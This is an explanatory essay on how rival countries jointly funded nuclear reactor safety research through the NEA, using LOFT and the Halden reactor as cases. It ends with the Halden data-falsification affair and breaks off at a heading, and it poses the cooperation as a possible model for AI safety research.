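# International Cooperation on Nuclear Reactor Safety Research as a Model for AI

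## What is reactor safety research, and what did states keep to themselves?

Reactor safety research is the study of how nuclear power reactors fail and how to stop a failure from spreading radioactive material. It relies on experiments, most of them on scaled-down models of reactor parts, and on computer programs that calculate how an accident would unfold. Since 1958, countries whose companies compete to sell reactors have jointly funded part of this work. They cooperate mainly through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a Paris-based body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The NEA's online list, *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*, includes close to 60 completed projects. Over the same decades, these countries kept weapons design, submarine reactors and most of the sensitive fuel technology to themselves.

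Could rival states and firms pool research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, while still competing on capability? AI capability means what a system can do, such as writing software or finding flaws in a computer network. AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them or because they act against their developers' intentions. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and training methods that keep a system within its instructions. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. One difficulty is that a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product, so sharing a safety result can give a rival a commercial advantage. Reactor research has faced the same difficulty, most visibly in nuclear fuel.

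### How a water-cooled reactor works

Most power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel, and the most common type is the pressurised water reactor. *Nuclear Power Reactor Core Melt Accidents* (2023), a textbook from IRSN, the French state's technical institute for nuclear safety, gives the dimensions of the French reactors, which are typical. Their fuel is uranium dioxide pellets 8.2 mm across, stacked inside zirconium alloy tubes to form fuel rods. The tubes, called cladding, have walls 0.6 mm thick. A reactor that delivers 900 megawatts (MW) of electricity holds a little over 41,000 rods, containing 72.5 tonnes of enriched uranium.

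When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fragments heat the surrounding fuel and two or three new neutrons come out. The average number of these neutrons that go on to cause another fission is called *k*. The power holds steady when *k* is 1, grows exponentially when it is above 1, and falls as the chain reaction dies out when it is below 1. More than 99% of the neutrons appear almost instantly, and a reaction that could grow on those alone would grow too fast for any control system. The rest come from the decay of certain fragments, between a few tenths of a second and several tens of seconds later. Operators keep *k* low enough that the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, so power changes slowly enough for neutron-absorbing control rods to follow.

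The water also helps keep the reaction steady. It slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. If the core gets hotter, the water expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the reaction weakens.

Three separate loops of water carry heat away from the core. Water in the first loop passes through the core at about 300 °C, under a pressure of 155 bar that keeps it liquid. In the steam generators, it heats water in the second loop into steam, which drives the turbine. The third loop cools that steam back into water and releases the remaining heat into a river, the sea or a cooling tower. Keeping the loops separate keeps the radioactive water from the core inside the plant.

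Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the core goes on producing heat because the fragments left over from fission are radioactive and keep decaying. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 to 7% of full power according to Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer; the European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *residual heat* gives about 5% for the first seconds. An hour later it has fallen to roughly 1.5%. For the 900 MW reactor, IRSN gives 40 MW after an hour and 16 MW after a day. Forty megawatts will boil away some 60 tonnes of water an hour. Operators have to keep replacing or cooling that water, and pumps usually need electricity. Even after three years, spent fuel gives off about 2 kilowatts per tonne, according to the European Nuclear Society.

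### From lost cooling to release

Cooling can fail in two main ways. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a leak or broken pipe drains the water from around the core. In the other, the pipes stay intact, but the pumps stop or the plant has nowhere to release the heat, and the water boils off.

Either way, the top of the core is eventually surrounded by steam, which cools it poorly. The cladding softens, swells under the pressure of the gas inside it and bursts, releasing the first radioactive gases. At higher temperatures, the zirconium reacts with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat, which speeds up the damage. If nobody restores cooling, fuel, cladding and structural metal melt into a mixture that engineers call corium. An accident that badly damages or melts the core is called a severe accident.

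The course of the accident then depends on where the corium goes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012) sets out the possibilities. Corium may drop into water at the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and cause a steam explosion. It may also melt through the vessel and erode the concrete floor, producing more hydrogen and other gases. The containment, a thick concrete building around the vessel, is the last barrier before the open air. Burning hydrogen or a slow build-up of gas can break it, and the corium can melt through its base. Radioactive material can also bypass an intact containment, for example through ruptured steam generator tubes. The harm outside depends on how much material escapes, in what chemical form, and how long people have had to leave.

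### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling circuit stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency injection that would have replaced the lost coolant. Very little radioactivity got out. Investigators did not discover until 1985 that a large part of the core had melted, according to IRSN.

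Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a different type, which used graphite rather than water to slow the neutrons. On 26 April 1986, during a badly run electrical test, its chain reaction ran out of control. The surge in power destroyed the core, and explosions tore open the building, which had no Western-style containment. Graphite burned, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days, spreading across much of Europe.

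The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors in operation shut down as designed. Then a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators, and the operators could not keep removing decay heat. Three cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings, and the plant released large amounts of radioactive material.

### What safety research measures

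The oldest branch deals with the flow of water and steam. In the 1970s regulators required designers to assume that the largest coolant pipe breaks clean through, with water pouring from both ends, and to show that emergency injection would keep the core coolable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency credits this requirement with setting off the largest nuclear safety research programmes in history. Engineers built test loops to study such breaks. PKL, in Germany, reproduces a 1,300 MW reactor at full height but 1/145 of its volume, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Full height matters because gravity drives the flow when the pumps are off. LOFT, in the United States, was about a fiftieth of full size by volume and had a nuclear core.

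Fuel researchers study when cladding fails. At the French test reactor CABRI, they expose rods that have spent years in a power station to a sudden pulse of power. At Studsvik, in Sweden, they study how irradiated cladding cracks, working by remote control in heavily shielded rooms. Other groups melt small amounts of core material to see how it damages steel and concrete. To study the containment, researchers release steam and light gases into large vessels and track where they collect, because a pocket of hydrogen under a ceiling is far more dangerous than the same amount spread thin. They also set fires in connected rooms and track how the smoke spreads.

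Reactor safety research also covers how people work. *Current State of Research on Pressurized Water Reactor Safety* (Couturier and Schwarz, 2023) describes studies of control-room design, how plants organise maintenance, and the growing use of subcontractors. This research became an international concern after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Its results are harder to express in equations than physical properties such as the strength of a tube.

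Laboratories cannot melt a full-size reactor to study an accident. The radioactive materials alone limit most tests to small quantities, and small tests can mislead because heat and steam behave differently at different sizes. IRSN describes how researchers instead apply laboratory findings to full-size plants through a safety code, a computer program that simulates how a reactor behaves in an accident. They first run narrow experiments that isolate one phenomenon, such as the oxidation of cladding in steam, and fit a mathematical model to it. They then combine many such models in the code. Finally, they run a few larger and much more expensive experiments in which many phenomena occur together, and compare the measurements with the code's results. If the two do not match, a model is wrong or something is missing, and the researchers revisit the models or run new tests.

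Work at PKL on diluted boron shows what an experiment can add. Operators dissolve boron in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons. After a small leak, steam from the core can leave the boron behind and condense in the steam generators, so that almost pure water collects in the pipes. If circulation resumed and pushed a slug of this water into the core, the chain reaction might start again. The PKL teams ran the sequence with borated water and measured the boron concentration. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that, even under adverse conditions, the concentration did not fall below 700 parts per million at the entrance to the vessel, and circulation did not restart in several loops at once. The agency considers the question settled experimentally, and the measurements are now used to check the codes.

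The codes still have two sources of error, according to IRSN. Their models rest on simplified physics and limited experimental data, and users feed in a simplified description of the actual plant. Couturier and Schwarz say that research needing a test reactor or a novel apparatus typically takes about ten years to yield results a safety assessor can use, so someone has to guess a decade ahead which questions will matter.

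### Who does the work

Vendors such as Westinghouse in the United States and Framatome in France design and sell reactors and fuel. Operators, usually electricity companies, run the plants and must show a national regulator that the plants are safe. The regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, grants or withholds the licence.

Many regulators rely on a technical support organisation, whose specialists check the operator's safety case. GRS does this in Germany, as IRSN did in France until the government merged it with the regulator in 2025. Couturier and Schwarz argue that such a body must do its own research to judge the operator's calculations independently. That gives governments a reason to pay for experiments even where industry already does research.

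Two international agencies matter most. The NEA, founded in 1958, serves a limited group of mostly wealthy industrial countries. Its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) brings together research managers and regulators' experts to identify open safety questions and review project proposals. The NEA has no budget for experiments, so the participants share the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has a much broader membership. World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an industry overview, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation within the United Nations system, set up in 1957. The IAEA writes safety standards, sends review teams to countries that ask for them, and runs safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

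### What stayed national

States kept nuclear weapons design out of their cooperation on reactor safety. American law has treated weapons design as secret since 1946, no matter who comes up with the idea, and the other nuclear-armed states guard their designs too. The United States and Britain have exchanged weapons information since 1958, but as military allies under a separate treaty.

States also kept naval reactors out of their cooperation, although most are pressurised water reactors and work on the same physical principles as power stations. Their compactness, quietness and long-lived fuel are military advantages. Here too the United States has made exceptions for close allies, first Britain and, since 2021, Australia.

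Fuel technology is hard to share because the same plant can serve civilian and military purposes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and French power reactors need 3 to 4.5%. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to that level can also enrich it to the roughly 90% suitable for a bomb. Reprocessing, the chemical treatment of spent fuel, recovers plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a warhead. States mostly kept both technologies to themselves, but there were exceptions. One of the NEA's first three ventures was Eurochemic, a jointly owned reprocessing company that European countries set up in Belgium in 1959. Its plant ran until 1975. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later built a shared enrichment business, Urenco.

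Vendors kept their detailed designs and manufacturing methods to themselves. Fuel was a difficult case because safety and commercial advantage overlapped. A cladding alloy that resists corrosion better is safer, and it also lets an operator leave the fuel in the reactor longer and get more electricity from it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that fuel research directly affects plant performance and therefore involves competition between vendors, but its members still ran joint projects on cladding.

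## Why did states share the cost of reactor safety experiments?

The main reason was the cost of keeping large test facilities open. A government usually built one at its own expense to settle a particular safety question, and ran the first tests as a national programme. Germany first used its PKL facility to compare emergency cooling systems that inject water at different points in the circuit. Switzerland used PANDA, a set of large connected vessels, to test cooling equipment for a new boiling water reactor. Once the original question was answered, the owner had less reason to keep paying for the building, special instruments and trained crew. Closing the facility saved money at once, but it also broke up the crew, and their knowledge of how to run the tests was lost.

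According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, owners offered their facilities to foreign partners primarily to share these costs. The partners got data without having to build the facility themselves.

Governments came to this arrangement gradually. After the NEA's first joint ventures, most of the world settled on water-cooled reactors, and countries ran their safety research as national programmes. By the early 1980s their research budgets were shrinking. The Three Mile Island accident had also added to the work, because researchers who had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks now had to study small leaks, which develop slowly enough for operators to improve or worsen the outcome.

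### The Loss-of-Fluid Test

The first NEA joint project devoted entirely to safety used the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho built to be subjected to accidents. Fell and Modro (1990) trace its history in *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project*. American planners conceived it in 1962 for a single test in which they would break a coolant pipe, provide no emergency cooling, and watch the core melt. Commercial reactors then grew much larger and acquired emergency cooling systems, and at hearings in 1972 and 1973 American regulators came under pressure to show that those systems worked. Engineers redesigned LOFT to test them before it opened in 1976.

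LOFT was one of the few facilities for studying loss-of-coolant accidents that had a nuclear core. The core held nine fuel assemblies, with rods half the normal length, and produced up to 50 MW of heat. One coolant loop worked normally, while the other contained a simulated break that released water and steam into a tank. In 1976 the United States General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, titled a collection of reports on LOFT *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility*.

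LOFT cost about $50 million a year to run, almost regardless of how many experiments the staff carried out. In July 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended closing it after the 1982 financial year unless industry took it over. The committee expected the planned tests to have covered most of what needed testing by then. It also noted that LOFT lost proportionally more heat than a power station, which made it a poor model for slow accidents. The Commission agreed to fund it only until mid-1983.

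Foreign specialists objected. Several countries already had staff in Idaho under bilateral agreements, and many used LOFT data to check their safety codes. They also wanted the facility and its crew to remain available in case an unexpected type of accident needed studying quickly. Early in 1982 American officials tried to extend the bilateral agreements, but they had no way to settle on one programme of tests through separate negotiations. The Department of Energy, which owned the site, then took the proposal to the NEA.

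The NEA's members discussed it in April 1982, and their experts met in June and July to choose the experiments. The Americans proposed a budget of $80 million. The United States would pay $30 million for experiments and $15 million for decommissioning, and other countries would contribute $35 million. By October the other countries had pledged $19.5 million:

| Country | Pledge, October 1982 (US$ million) |
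|---|---|
| United States | 55.2 |
| West Germany | 5.0 |
| Japan | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 |
| Italy | 2.5 |
| Sweden and Finland together | 1.0 |
| Switzerland | 0.7 |
| Austria | 0.3 |

The American share was 74%, or 63% excluding the $22.5 million that the United States had already committed to one of the tests. Nine countries held the first formal meeting in February 1983 and agreed on $91.2 million in funding, including $21.5 million for decommissioning. Spain became the tenth member in September 1984.

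This still saved the American regulator a considerable amount. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC DOE Interagency Agreement on LOFT Program Responsibility*, which took effect in October 1982, the Commission would give the project $25 million in the first year and $10 million in each of the next three. The Department of Energy took over the operation of LOFT and the eventual cost of decommissioning it.

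Each country had one of the nine seats on the management board, but the United States had more control than the others. Under the interagency agreement, the Commission kept the right to approve the conditions of one large-break test. Fell and Modro report that experts from the other countries had strongly supported this test because they expected the fuel cladding to swell and burst, releasing radioactive gases that they could measure. The Commission redefined it as a test of American licensing rules, intended to show that the cladding would not burst, so the partners had to plan another experiment to obtain a release. They also had almost no chance to change the first few tests, because the crew ran the first one less than two weeks after the board's first meeting.

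The LOFT project ran eight experiments and ended in 1989, at a total cost of about $100 million. Its members agreed that the reactor was irreplaceable but found no way to keep it, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* page. *The Decontamination, Decommissioning, and Demolition of Loss-of-Fluid Test Reactor* (Floerke, Borschel and Rhodes, 2007) reports that demolition ended in October 2006.

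### From a proposal to a project

LOFT's members had to work out their arrangements as they went. In 2002 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) issued guidelines that drew on its experience with earlier projects. It describes the procedure as follows.

1. An organisation that owns a facility or manages a national research project drafts a proposal, and its government submits it to the CSNI.
2. If the CSNI endorses the proposal, experts from interested countries meet to comment on the tests and give an idea of how many countries might join. A CSNI working group also reviews the plan.
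3. The NEA's staff draft an agreement. The proposing organisation adds a technical annex that sets out the experiments.
4. The NEA formally invites its member countries to take part, and the participants settle how to divide the cost. The host country typically pays half.
5. The proposing organisation becomes the operating agent and runs the experiments. A management board, on which the participants sit, controls the money and can change the programme. A technical group advises it.

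The fourth step is the hardest, because a project needs enough partners before it can start. Governments have dealt with this by making their pledges conditional. The 1982 pledges to LOFT held only if enough countries joined to meet the financial target. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) likewise planned to sign an agreement on reactor vessel tests at Sandia National Laboratories only if other countries also committed. Such a condition keeps a government from paying for a project that never starts, and each government knows that its own refusal might stop the project.

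Partners also have some influence after signing, because managers sometimes leave one or two tests undefined for them to choose in light of earlier results. Only participants can use the results at first, but the other NEA members gain access no later than three years after the project ends.

### What a partner pays

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's figures on its joint projects up to 2011 exclude Halden (the Norwegian research reactor), LOFT and Cabri, which cost far more than the rest. The remaining projects lasted four years and cost about €4 million on average, with costs ranging from roughly €1 million to €9 million. An average of 15 organisations took part in each: seven safety organisations, six research organisations and two from industry. One country may send several organisations. France, for example, had three in a project on containment.

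If a project costs *B*, the host pays a fraction *h* of it, and there are *n* participants including the host, an equal division of the rest gives each partner a bill of

(1 − *h*) × *B* / (*n* − 1).

If the host pays half the cost of an average €4 million project, the 14 partners split the remaining €2 million. Each pays about €143,000, or €36,000 a year for four years, and receives all the data. A partner running the same experiments alone would have to pay the full €4 million and find a facility.

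Real projects divide costs less evenly, as the LOFT pledges show, but the order of magnitude is realistic. The Sandia project was estimated to cost $1.875 million over three years, assuming seven countries took part. The American share was about $1 million, slightly more than half. If the seven included the United States, the other six would have paid an average of about $146,000 each.

Individual projects differed widely from the averages. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) listed 17 nuclear safety projects then under way. The smallest experimental project, which studied how iodine behaves in a reactor containment, had a budget of €0.9 million and participants from ten countries. The Cabri fuel tests had a budget of about €74 million for 2000 to 2015. Several projects only collected records of failures and cost about €100,000 a year or less.

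None of these budgets includes the cost of building the facility. A partner that joins PKL for four years helps pay for the tests, but German institutions have already paid for the loop. Membership is therefore a bargain for the partners, but sharing costs this way depends on some country having built the facility for its own reasons.

### Reviews of facilities at risk

By the 1990s, the CSNI was worried that member countries were closing facilities faster than anyone could replace them. It set up a group of senior experts in 1992 to review safety research, and a second in 1995 to look at facilities. The second group urged the committee to organise joint projects itself rather than wait for proposals. A third group then examined facilities in danger of closure. It completed its recommendations in 1999, and the NEA published them in 2001. The table shows what became of the main facilities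 it considered.

| Facility | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| PKL | Cooling circuits | Joint projects from 2001 |
| PANDA | Steam and gas in containments | Joint projects from 2001 |
| LSTF | Cooling circuits at full pressure | Joint projects from 2005, when it was close to shutting |
| RASPLAV | Corium in the reactor vessel | Follow-on joint projects from about 2000 |
| MACE | Corium on concrete | Joint projects from 2002 |
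| KROTOS | Steam explosions | Standby, then a joint project from 2008 |
| FARO | Steam explosions | Shut down |
| SPES | Cooling circuits | No joint project, because the host country gave no support |

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says five key facilities were preserved between 2000 and 2006, and attributes all the projects launched after 2000 to the group's advice. That account comes from a former chairman of the CSNI and a former chairman of its Programme Review Group, who were describing their own committee's work. Some of the facilities' owners might have found other funding. The case of LSTF, in Japan, is still fairly persuasive, because its joint project began only when the facility faced closure.

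A further review, published in 2007, was more selective. It ranked open safety questions by importance and by how much researchers already knew, identified which facilities could answer them, and proposed only four of those facilities for joint projects in the short term. In 2009, another CSNI group, which looked at gas-cooled reactors, recommended a project at Japan's High-temperature Engineering Test Reactor, the only experimental reactor of its kind available in the member countries (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). Seven countries started a project there in 2011, with a budget of €3 million.

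The CSNI updated its review of facilities again in 2021, but the losses continued. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary and Main Outcomes of the NEA Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* (2024) lists the closure of Halden in 2018 and the expected closures of PKL in 2024 and LSTF soon afterwards. Foreign researchers had also lost access to two Russian facilities, the MIR reactor and the PSB-VVER test loop. Joint projects had extended the lives of PKL and LSTF by roughly two decades. The agency cites funding as the main cause of such losses and recommends longer commitments to groups of facilities instead of separate agreements for each series of tests.

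### Limits of the cost explanation

Cost explains well why states shared LOFT and Cabri. It is a less convincing explanation for the average project, since a large industrial country could find €1 million a year if it badly wanted the data. Such a country often lacked a suitable facility, or room in its research budget for another programme. Regulators also wanted foreign colleagues to accept the same evidence before declaring a safety question closed. Fell and Modro add that many countries saw cooperation as the most effective way to train experts who could judge safety claims for themselves.

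If countries had wanted only to save money, we would expect more of them to have stayed out and waited. A country that declines to join an NEA project can usually get the data for free a few years later, and in the average project its absence would add only about €11,000 to each remaining partner's bill. France may have done this with LOFT. It supported continued use of the facility but told the others that it could not take part, and organisations in any NEA member country can now request the data. Fell and Modro do not give France's reason, so it may have had a budget problem rather than chosen to wait. The partners' pledges fell well short of the $35 million the Americans had hoped for, and the United States covered most of the cost.

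However, an outsider that waits for the results of a four-year project with a three-year delay may receive the first ones seven years late. It also has no say in the tests, and its engineers miss the meetings at which participants work out what the measurements mean. The benefits of joining seem to have been enough to fill most projects when membership cost about €36,000 a year, but they would be a weaker inducement if it cost millions.

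Pooling has also left the projects dependent on a small number of public bodies. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledged in 2024 that some governmental organisations fund most of its safety projects, and that these organisations doubt they can pay for more. It wants more money from industry, but companies bring conflicts of interest and are often reluctant to disclose data. A national decision can also damage research abroad. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collective Statement Concerning Nuclear Safety Research* (2003) describes how Japanese industry withdrew support for an advanced reactor in the mid-1990s. Within months, this virtually ended a Japanese research programme on fuel containing plutonium, with serious consequences for experiments in Europe.

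Perhaps the most awkward problem is that a project can become a way of keeping a facility open. In 1999 the CSNI's reviewers began with facilities in danger of closing and looked for work that would save them. In the 2003 statement, the agency advised research managers to set priorities before defining programmes, and to close a programme once it had met its objectives. Yet its diagram of good practice has a separate box for programmes or facilities "needed to maintain key infrastructure", and a facility owner can always argue that its facility belongs there. PKL shows how hard it is to judge such a claim. After its teams had settled the question of diluted boron, the partners proposed tests on other subjects. These tests were relevant to working reactors, but the partners might not have chosen them if PKL had not been available.

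There is a good argument for keeping some research facilities open even when no urgent question requires them. At the start of the 1980s, regulators in the United States, and then in other countries, decided that nuclear fuel no longer needed their attention, and some stopped their fuel safety research for 10 to 15 years. They reversed the decision in the mid-1990s, by which time operators were leaving fuel in reactors for longer and tests at Cabri had raised new doubts about how well corroded cladding would withstand a sudden surge of power.

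## How did the Halden Reactor Project last sixty years, and why did its reactor close?

The Halden reactor in south-east Norway ran from 1959 to 2018 and tested fuel for a group of countries that had agreed to share it before it was finished. Their project is the NEA's oldest.

Norway's Institutt for Atomenergi, now the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), began work on the reactor in 1956. Its planners first had ship propulsion in mind but built an experimental reactor on land. According to *The Halden Boiling Heavy Water Reactor*, an early technical report, they wanted to study a reactor that boiled heavy water at a power above 10 MW. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs few neutrons, and Norway already produced it. A wood-processing company owned the site and agreed to take the reactor's steam.

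Seven countries signed the founding agreement in June 1958. The members have revised and renewed it every three years since (NEA, 2008), and by 2008 they included 130 organisations.

### Testing fuel inside a working reactor

The reactor stood in a hillside cavern that staff reached through a tunnel. IRSN's *Information note on iodine releases associated with the October 2016 incident* (2017) gives its maximum output as 25 MW of heat, with the water at about 240 °C and 30 bar. Commercial reactors run hotter and at higher pressure, so IFE built closed circuits into the core to reproduce those conditions around the test rods. In 2018 the core held about 30 test rigs, according to World Nuclear News' *Norway considers future of Halden research reactor*.

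Halden specialised in measuring fuel while the reactor was running. Technicians fitted the fuel rods with sensors for properties such as temperature and gas pressure. Cables carried the signals out of the core as small voltages, which software converted into degrees or bar. This let researchers follow how a rod changed during irradiation, whereas cutting it open afterwards would show only its final state.

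The IFA-650 tests show why this was useful. Most early experiments on loss-of-coolant accidents had used fresh fuel rather than fuel with a high burn-up. Burn-up is the energy a kilogram of uranium has released, measured in megawatt-days (MWd), and it rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. In each test, the team put a short fuel rod in one of the closed circuits and let the water escape. The rod then heated up from its own fission power and an electric heater around it, which simulated the heat from neighbouring rods.

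For the fourth test, researchers used a piece of a commercial reactor's fuel rod with a very high burn-up of 92 MWd per kilogram. The cladding failed 336 seconds after the water began to escape, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *LOCA IFA-650.4*. NEA's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) reports that the fuel broke up severely and that pieces came out when the cladding ballooned and burst. In tests on fuel with burn-ups up to about 67 MWd per kilogram, researchers had seen fairly large fragments that moved only a little within the swollen part of the rod.

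Fuel that slides down into the swollen part heats the cladding where it is already damaged. Sweden's radiation safety regulator, SSM (2017), checked its computer models against the Halden tests and similar ones at Studsvik. It found that calculations can considerably underestimate the cladding's temperature and oxidation if they leave out this movement. A single rod at 92 MWd per kilogram could not show at what burn-up the danger begins, so the Halden project also tested rods at 61, 83 and 90.

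### Testing control-room crews

From about 1970, IFE also studied reactor operators. It built a simulated control room, HAMMLAB, and brought in licensed crews from working power stations to handle simulated accidents.

The best-known of these experiments tested human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a particular task. Safety assessors use these estimates to calculate a plant's overall risk, but they had little evidence that the methods worked. Between October and December 2006, 14 crews of three operators each faced two emergencies in HAMMLAB: a broken steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater to the steam generators. Each emergency had a textbook version and a harder one, so the design called for 56 runs. The researchers defined nine possible crew failures for the broken tube alone. Teams of analysts used different methods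 to predict where the crews would have trouble, and the researchers compared these predictions with what the crews did.

Organisations from ten countries took part. *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, reports one phase of the study and had authors from Norway, the United States, Switzerland, Finland and Mexico. The American regulator, the NRC, published the overall conclusions, which assessed each method's strengths and weaknesses against the crews' actual performance. The evidence about the crews was better than the evidence about the methods. Most methods had only one team of analysts, so a poor prediction might have come from the method or from the people using it. A follow-up study in the United States looked at the difference between these two sources of error.

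Recruiting 14 licensed crews for an experiment would have been difficult for any single country. By 2018, more than 60 crews had taken part in such studies at Halden, in over 250 simulator runs.

### Three-year programmes and private contracts

The members negotiated a new research programme and budget every three years. They had a management board like those of later joint projects, and could send their own staff to work at Halden. World Nuclear News puts Norway's share of the programme's cost at about 30%, and other accounts put it at 35%. Both figures are well below the half that a host typically pays in the NEA's newer projects.

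This short cycle probably helped the project last. No government had to promise money for decades, and the members could change the research topics as their needs changed. The cycle was harder on IFE, which had to keep a reactor licensed, staffed and in repair for the long term while the members committed for only three years at a time.

IFE also sold tests to individual clients, mostly large nuclear companies and industry bodies. All members of the joint programme saw its results, but under a private contract the client specified the test and owned the data, which IFE had to keep confidential. Both kinds of work used the same reactor and many of the same staff.

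Access to the project also depended on governments. According to Daily Energy Insider's *Legislation to restore nuclear cooperation agreement with Norway*, the nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Norway expired in 2014, which restricted American use of the project until a new agreement took effect.

### The closure

On 17 October 2016, during a maintenance shutdown, staff removed a test assembly from the reactor. Three days later they detected rising levels of radioactive gas and found that several of the assembly's rods were damaged. On 24 October, iodine escaped into the reactor building while staff were handling these rods, and they had to evacuate. About 160 megabecquerels of iodine-131 reached the environment, or 5% of the annual limit in IFE's permit, and the releases continued into November.

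DW's *Radioactive leak at Norway nuclear reactor* (2016) reports that the quantities were small, but that the regulator did not hear of the leak until the next day. Bellona (2017), an environmental campaign group, says that the regulator then withdrew IFE's permission to run the reactor. The regulator had been supervising IFE since 2014 because of the institute's weak safety culture.

The reactor later went back into service but shut down for good in March 2018. During a scheduled inspection, staff found a fault in the first isolation valve downstream of the reactor vessel. Suppliers needed 12 to 15 months to deliver a replacement, so the reactor would be idle until about mid-2019. Its licence was due to expire at the end of 2020, and IFE had to decide that year whether to apply for another.

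IFE's board decided on 27 June 2018 not to apply and not to restart the reactor. Its statement, *IFE decides to close the Halden Reactor, but continues nuclear research activities* (2018), gives the reasons. IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years, mainly because of the market for the reactor's services. In 2018 it needed extraordinary funding from the Norwegian government, which it could not count on in future. The board judged the financial risk too great for IFE, a self-owning foundation, to carry alone. The employees' representatives voted against closure.

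The reactor was idle that summer because of the valve, but IFE decided never to run it again mainly for financial reasons. It did not list the 2016 leak among them. The reactor had been losing about €2.6 million a year, which the project's 20 or so member countries could have covered at roughly €130,000 each. However, IFE's review had concluded that further operation would need much more money, as well as guarantees against future losses. IFE had also worked on a new system of membership fees. IFE said that many countries regarded the reactor as a strategic asset, but neither they nor Norway took on the risk of keeping it.

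Less than two weeks after the decision, American and European specialists met at Idaho National Laboratory to look for alternatives. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Leads Effort to Fill Testing Void Created by Norwegian Reactor Shutdown* (2018) reports that three groups of fuel vendors had planned experiments at Halden and had to place them elsewhere. The participants agreed that other reactors could do much of the work but none could do all of it. Sven van den Berghe, of the Belgian research centre SCK-CEN, said the industry "will not put all its eggs in one basket again". The NEA has since set up FIDES-II, a framework for fuel tests that does not depend on a single reactor.

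### Falsified tests

In spring 2019, while IFE was interviewing staff about the reorganisation and planning a database of the reactor's old results, some employees came forward to say that part of the data might be false. IFE hired outside investigators, who examined eight private projects for seven clients and found misconduct in five projects for four clients. "What was reported to customers is not what the tests actually showed," IFE's director told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK (Bellona, 2020).

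The Norwegian nuclear regulator, now called DSA, supervised the investigation and published its own findings in October 2024. DSA's *Tilsyn ved Institutt for energiteknikk* (2024) describes two kinds of deception. In some projects, IFE staff added a routine, hidden from ordinary users, to the software that converted the sensors' millivolts into physical units. The routine adjusted the raw signals before conversion so that the results matched the conditions the client had paid for. A project for Mitsubishi was affected from July 1999 to November 2002.

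In other projects, staff changed the apparatus without telling the client. They reversed the direction of flow in an experiment for AECL, the Canadian state nuclear company. DSA dates this change to 1995–2016, although IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* places all the misconduct between 1995 and 2003. In at least one case IFE kept two sets of drawings, one for the client and an accurate one for itself.

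For *Haldenreaktorens hemmelige kunde i USA*, the journalist Ramsdal (2022) obtained a memo by the investigators through an American freedom of information request. It concerned tests in the 1990s for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body. IFE was supposed to imitate a fuel rod with a tiny crack by letting in water through valves no more than 50 mm from the fuel. The valves failed in the first test. According to the memo, IFE developed better ones for the second test but used ordinary valves about 16 metres away, outside the reactor, which made the test a poor imitation of a real leak. Ramsdal could not establish whether the investigators ultimately found misconduct in this project. In 2021 EPRI was still offering a report based on the test for $95,000, and published drawings showed the valves inside the core.

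Three of the four clients told IFE that the misconduct had not affected safety, either because they had not used the results or because the results mattered little. The fourth had not answered when DSA finished its report. One altered experiment caused a leak at Halden in 1997, which released 5.7% of the annual limit for iodine-131. DSA found no sign that IFE had reported it. IFE referred the affair to Norway's economic crime police in 2020, and DSA later decided to do the same.

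DSA attributes the deception to financial pressure, poor management and a weak safety culture. In the early 1990s IFE was short of funds and depended on large private contracts. If a test went wrong, IFE risked costly delays, compensation claims or the loss of the client. Some managers at the time took part in the deception or knew about it.

IFE says the investigation established that there were no irregularities in the joint programme, on which many countries relied. DSA says more cautiously that the investigators found no evidence of any, based on spot checks, documents and interviews. The investigators argued that the programme was protected because all the member countries could see its results. That is only partly convincing, since a member looking at converted data could not have seen the hidden routine either. The terms of payment may have mattered as much, because a private client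 might demand its money back after a failed test, while the members shared the cost and could agree to change the programme.

The usual protection against false data is for someone else to repeat the experiment. Halden's customers could not easily do that, because they had come to Halden for its combination of instruments and test circuits. They had to trust IFE's account of how it ran each test. The deception came to light only after the reactor had closed, when IFE's own employees reported it.

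### What continued

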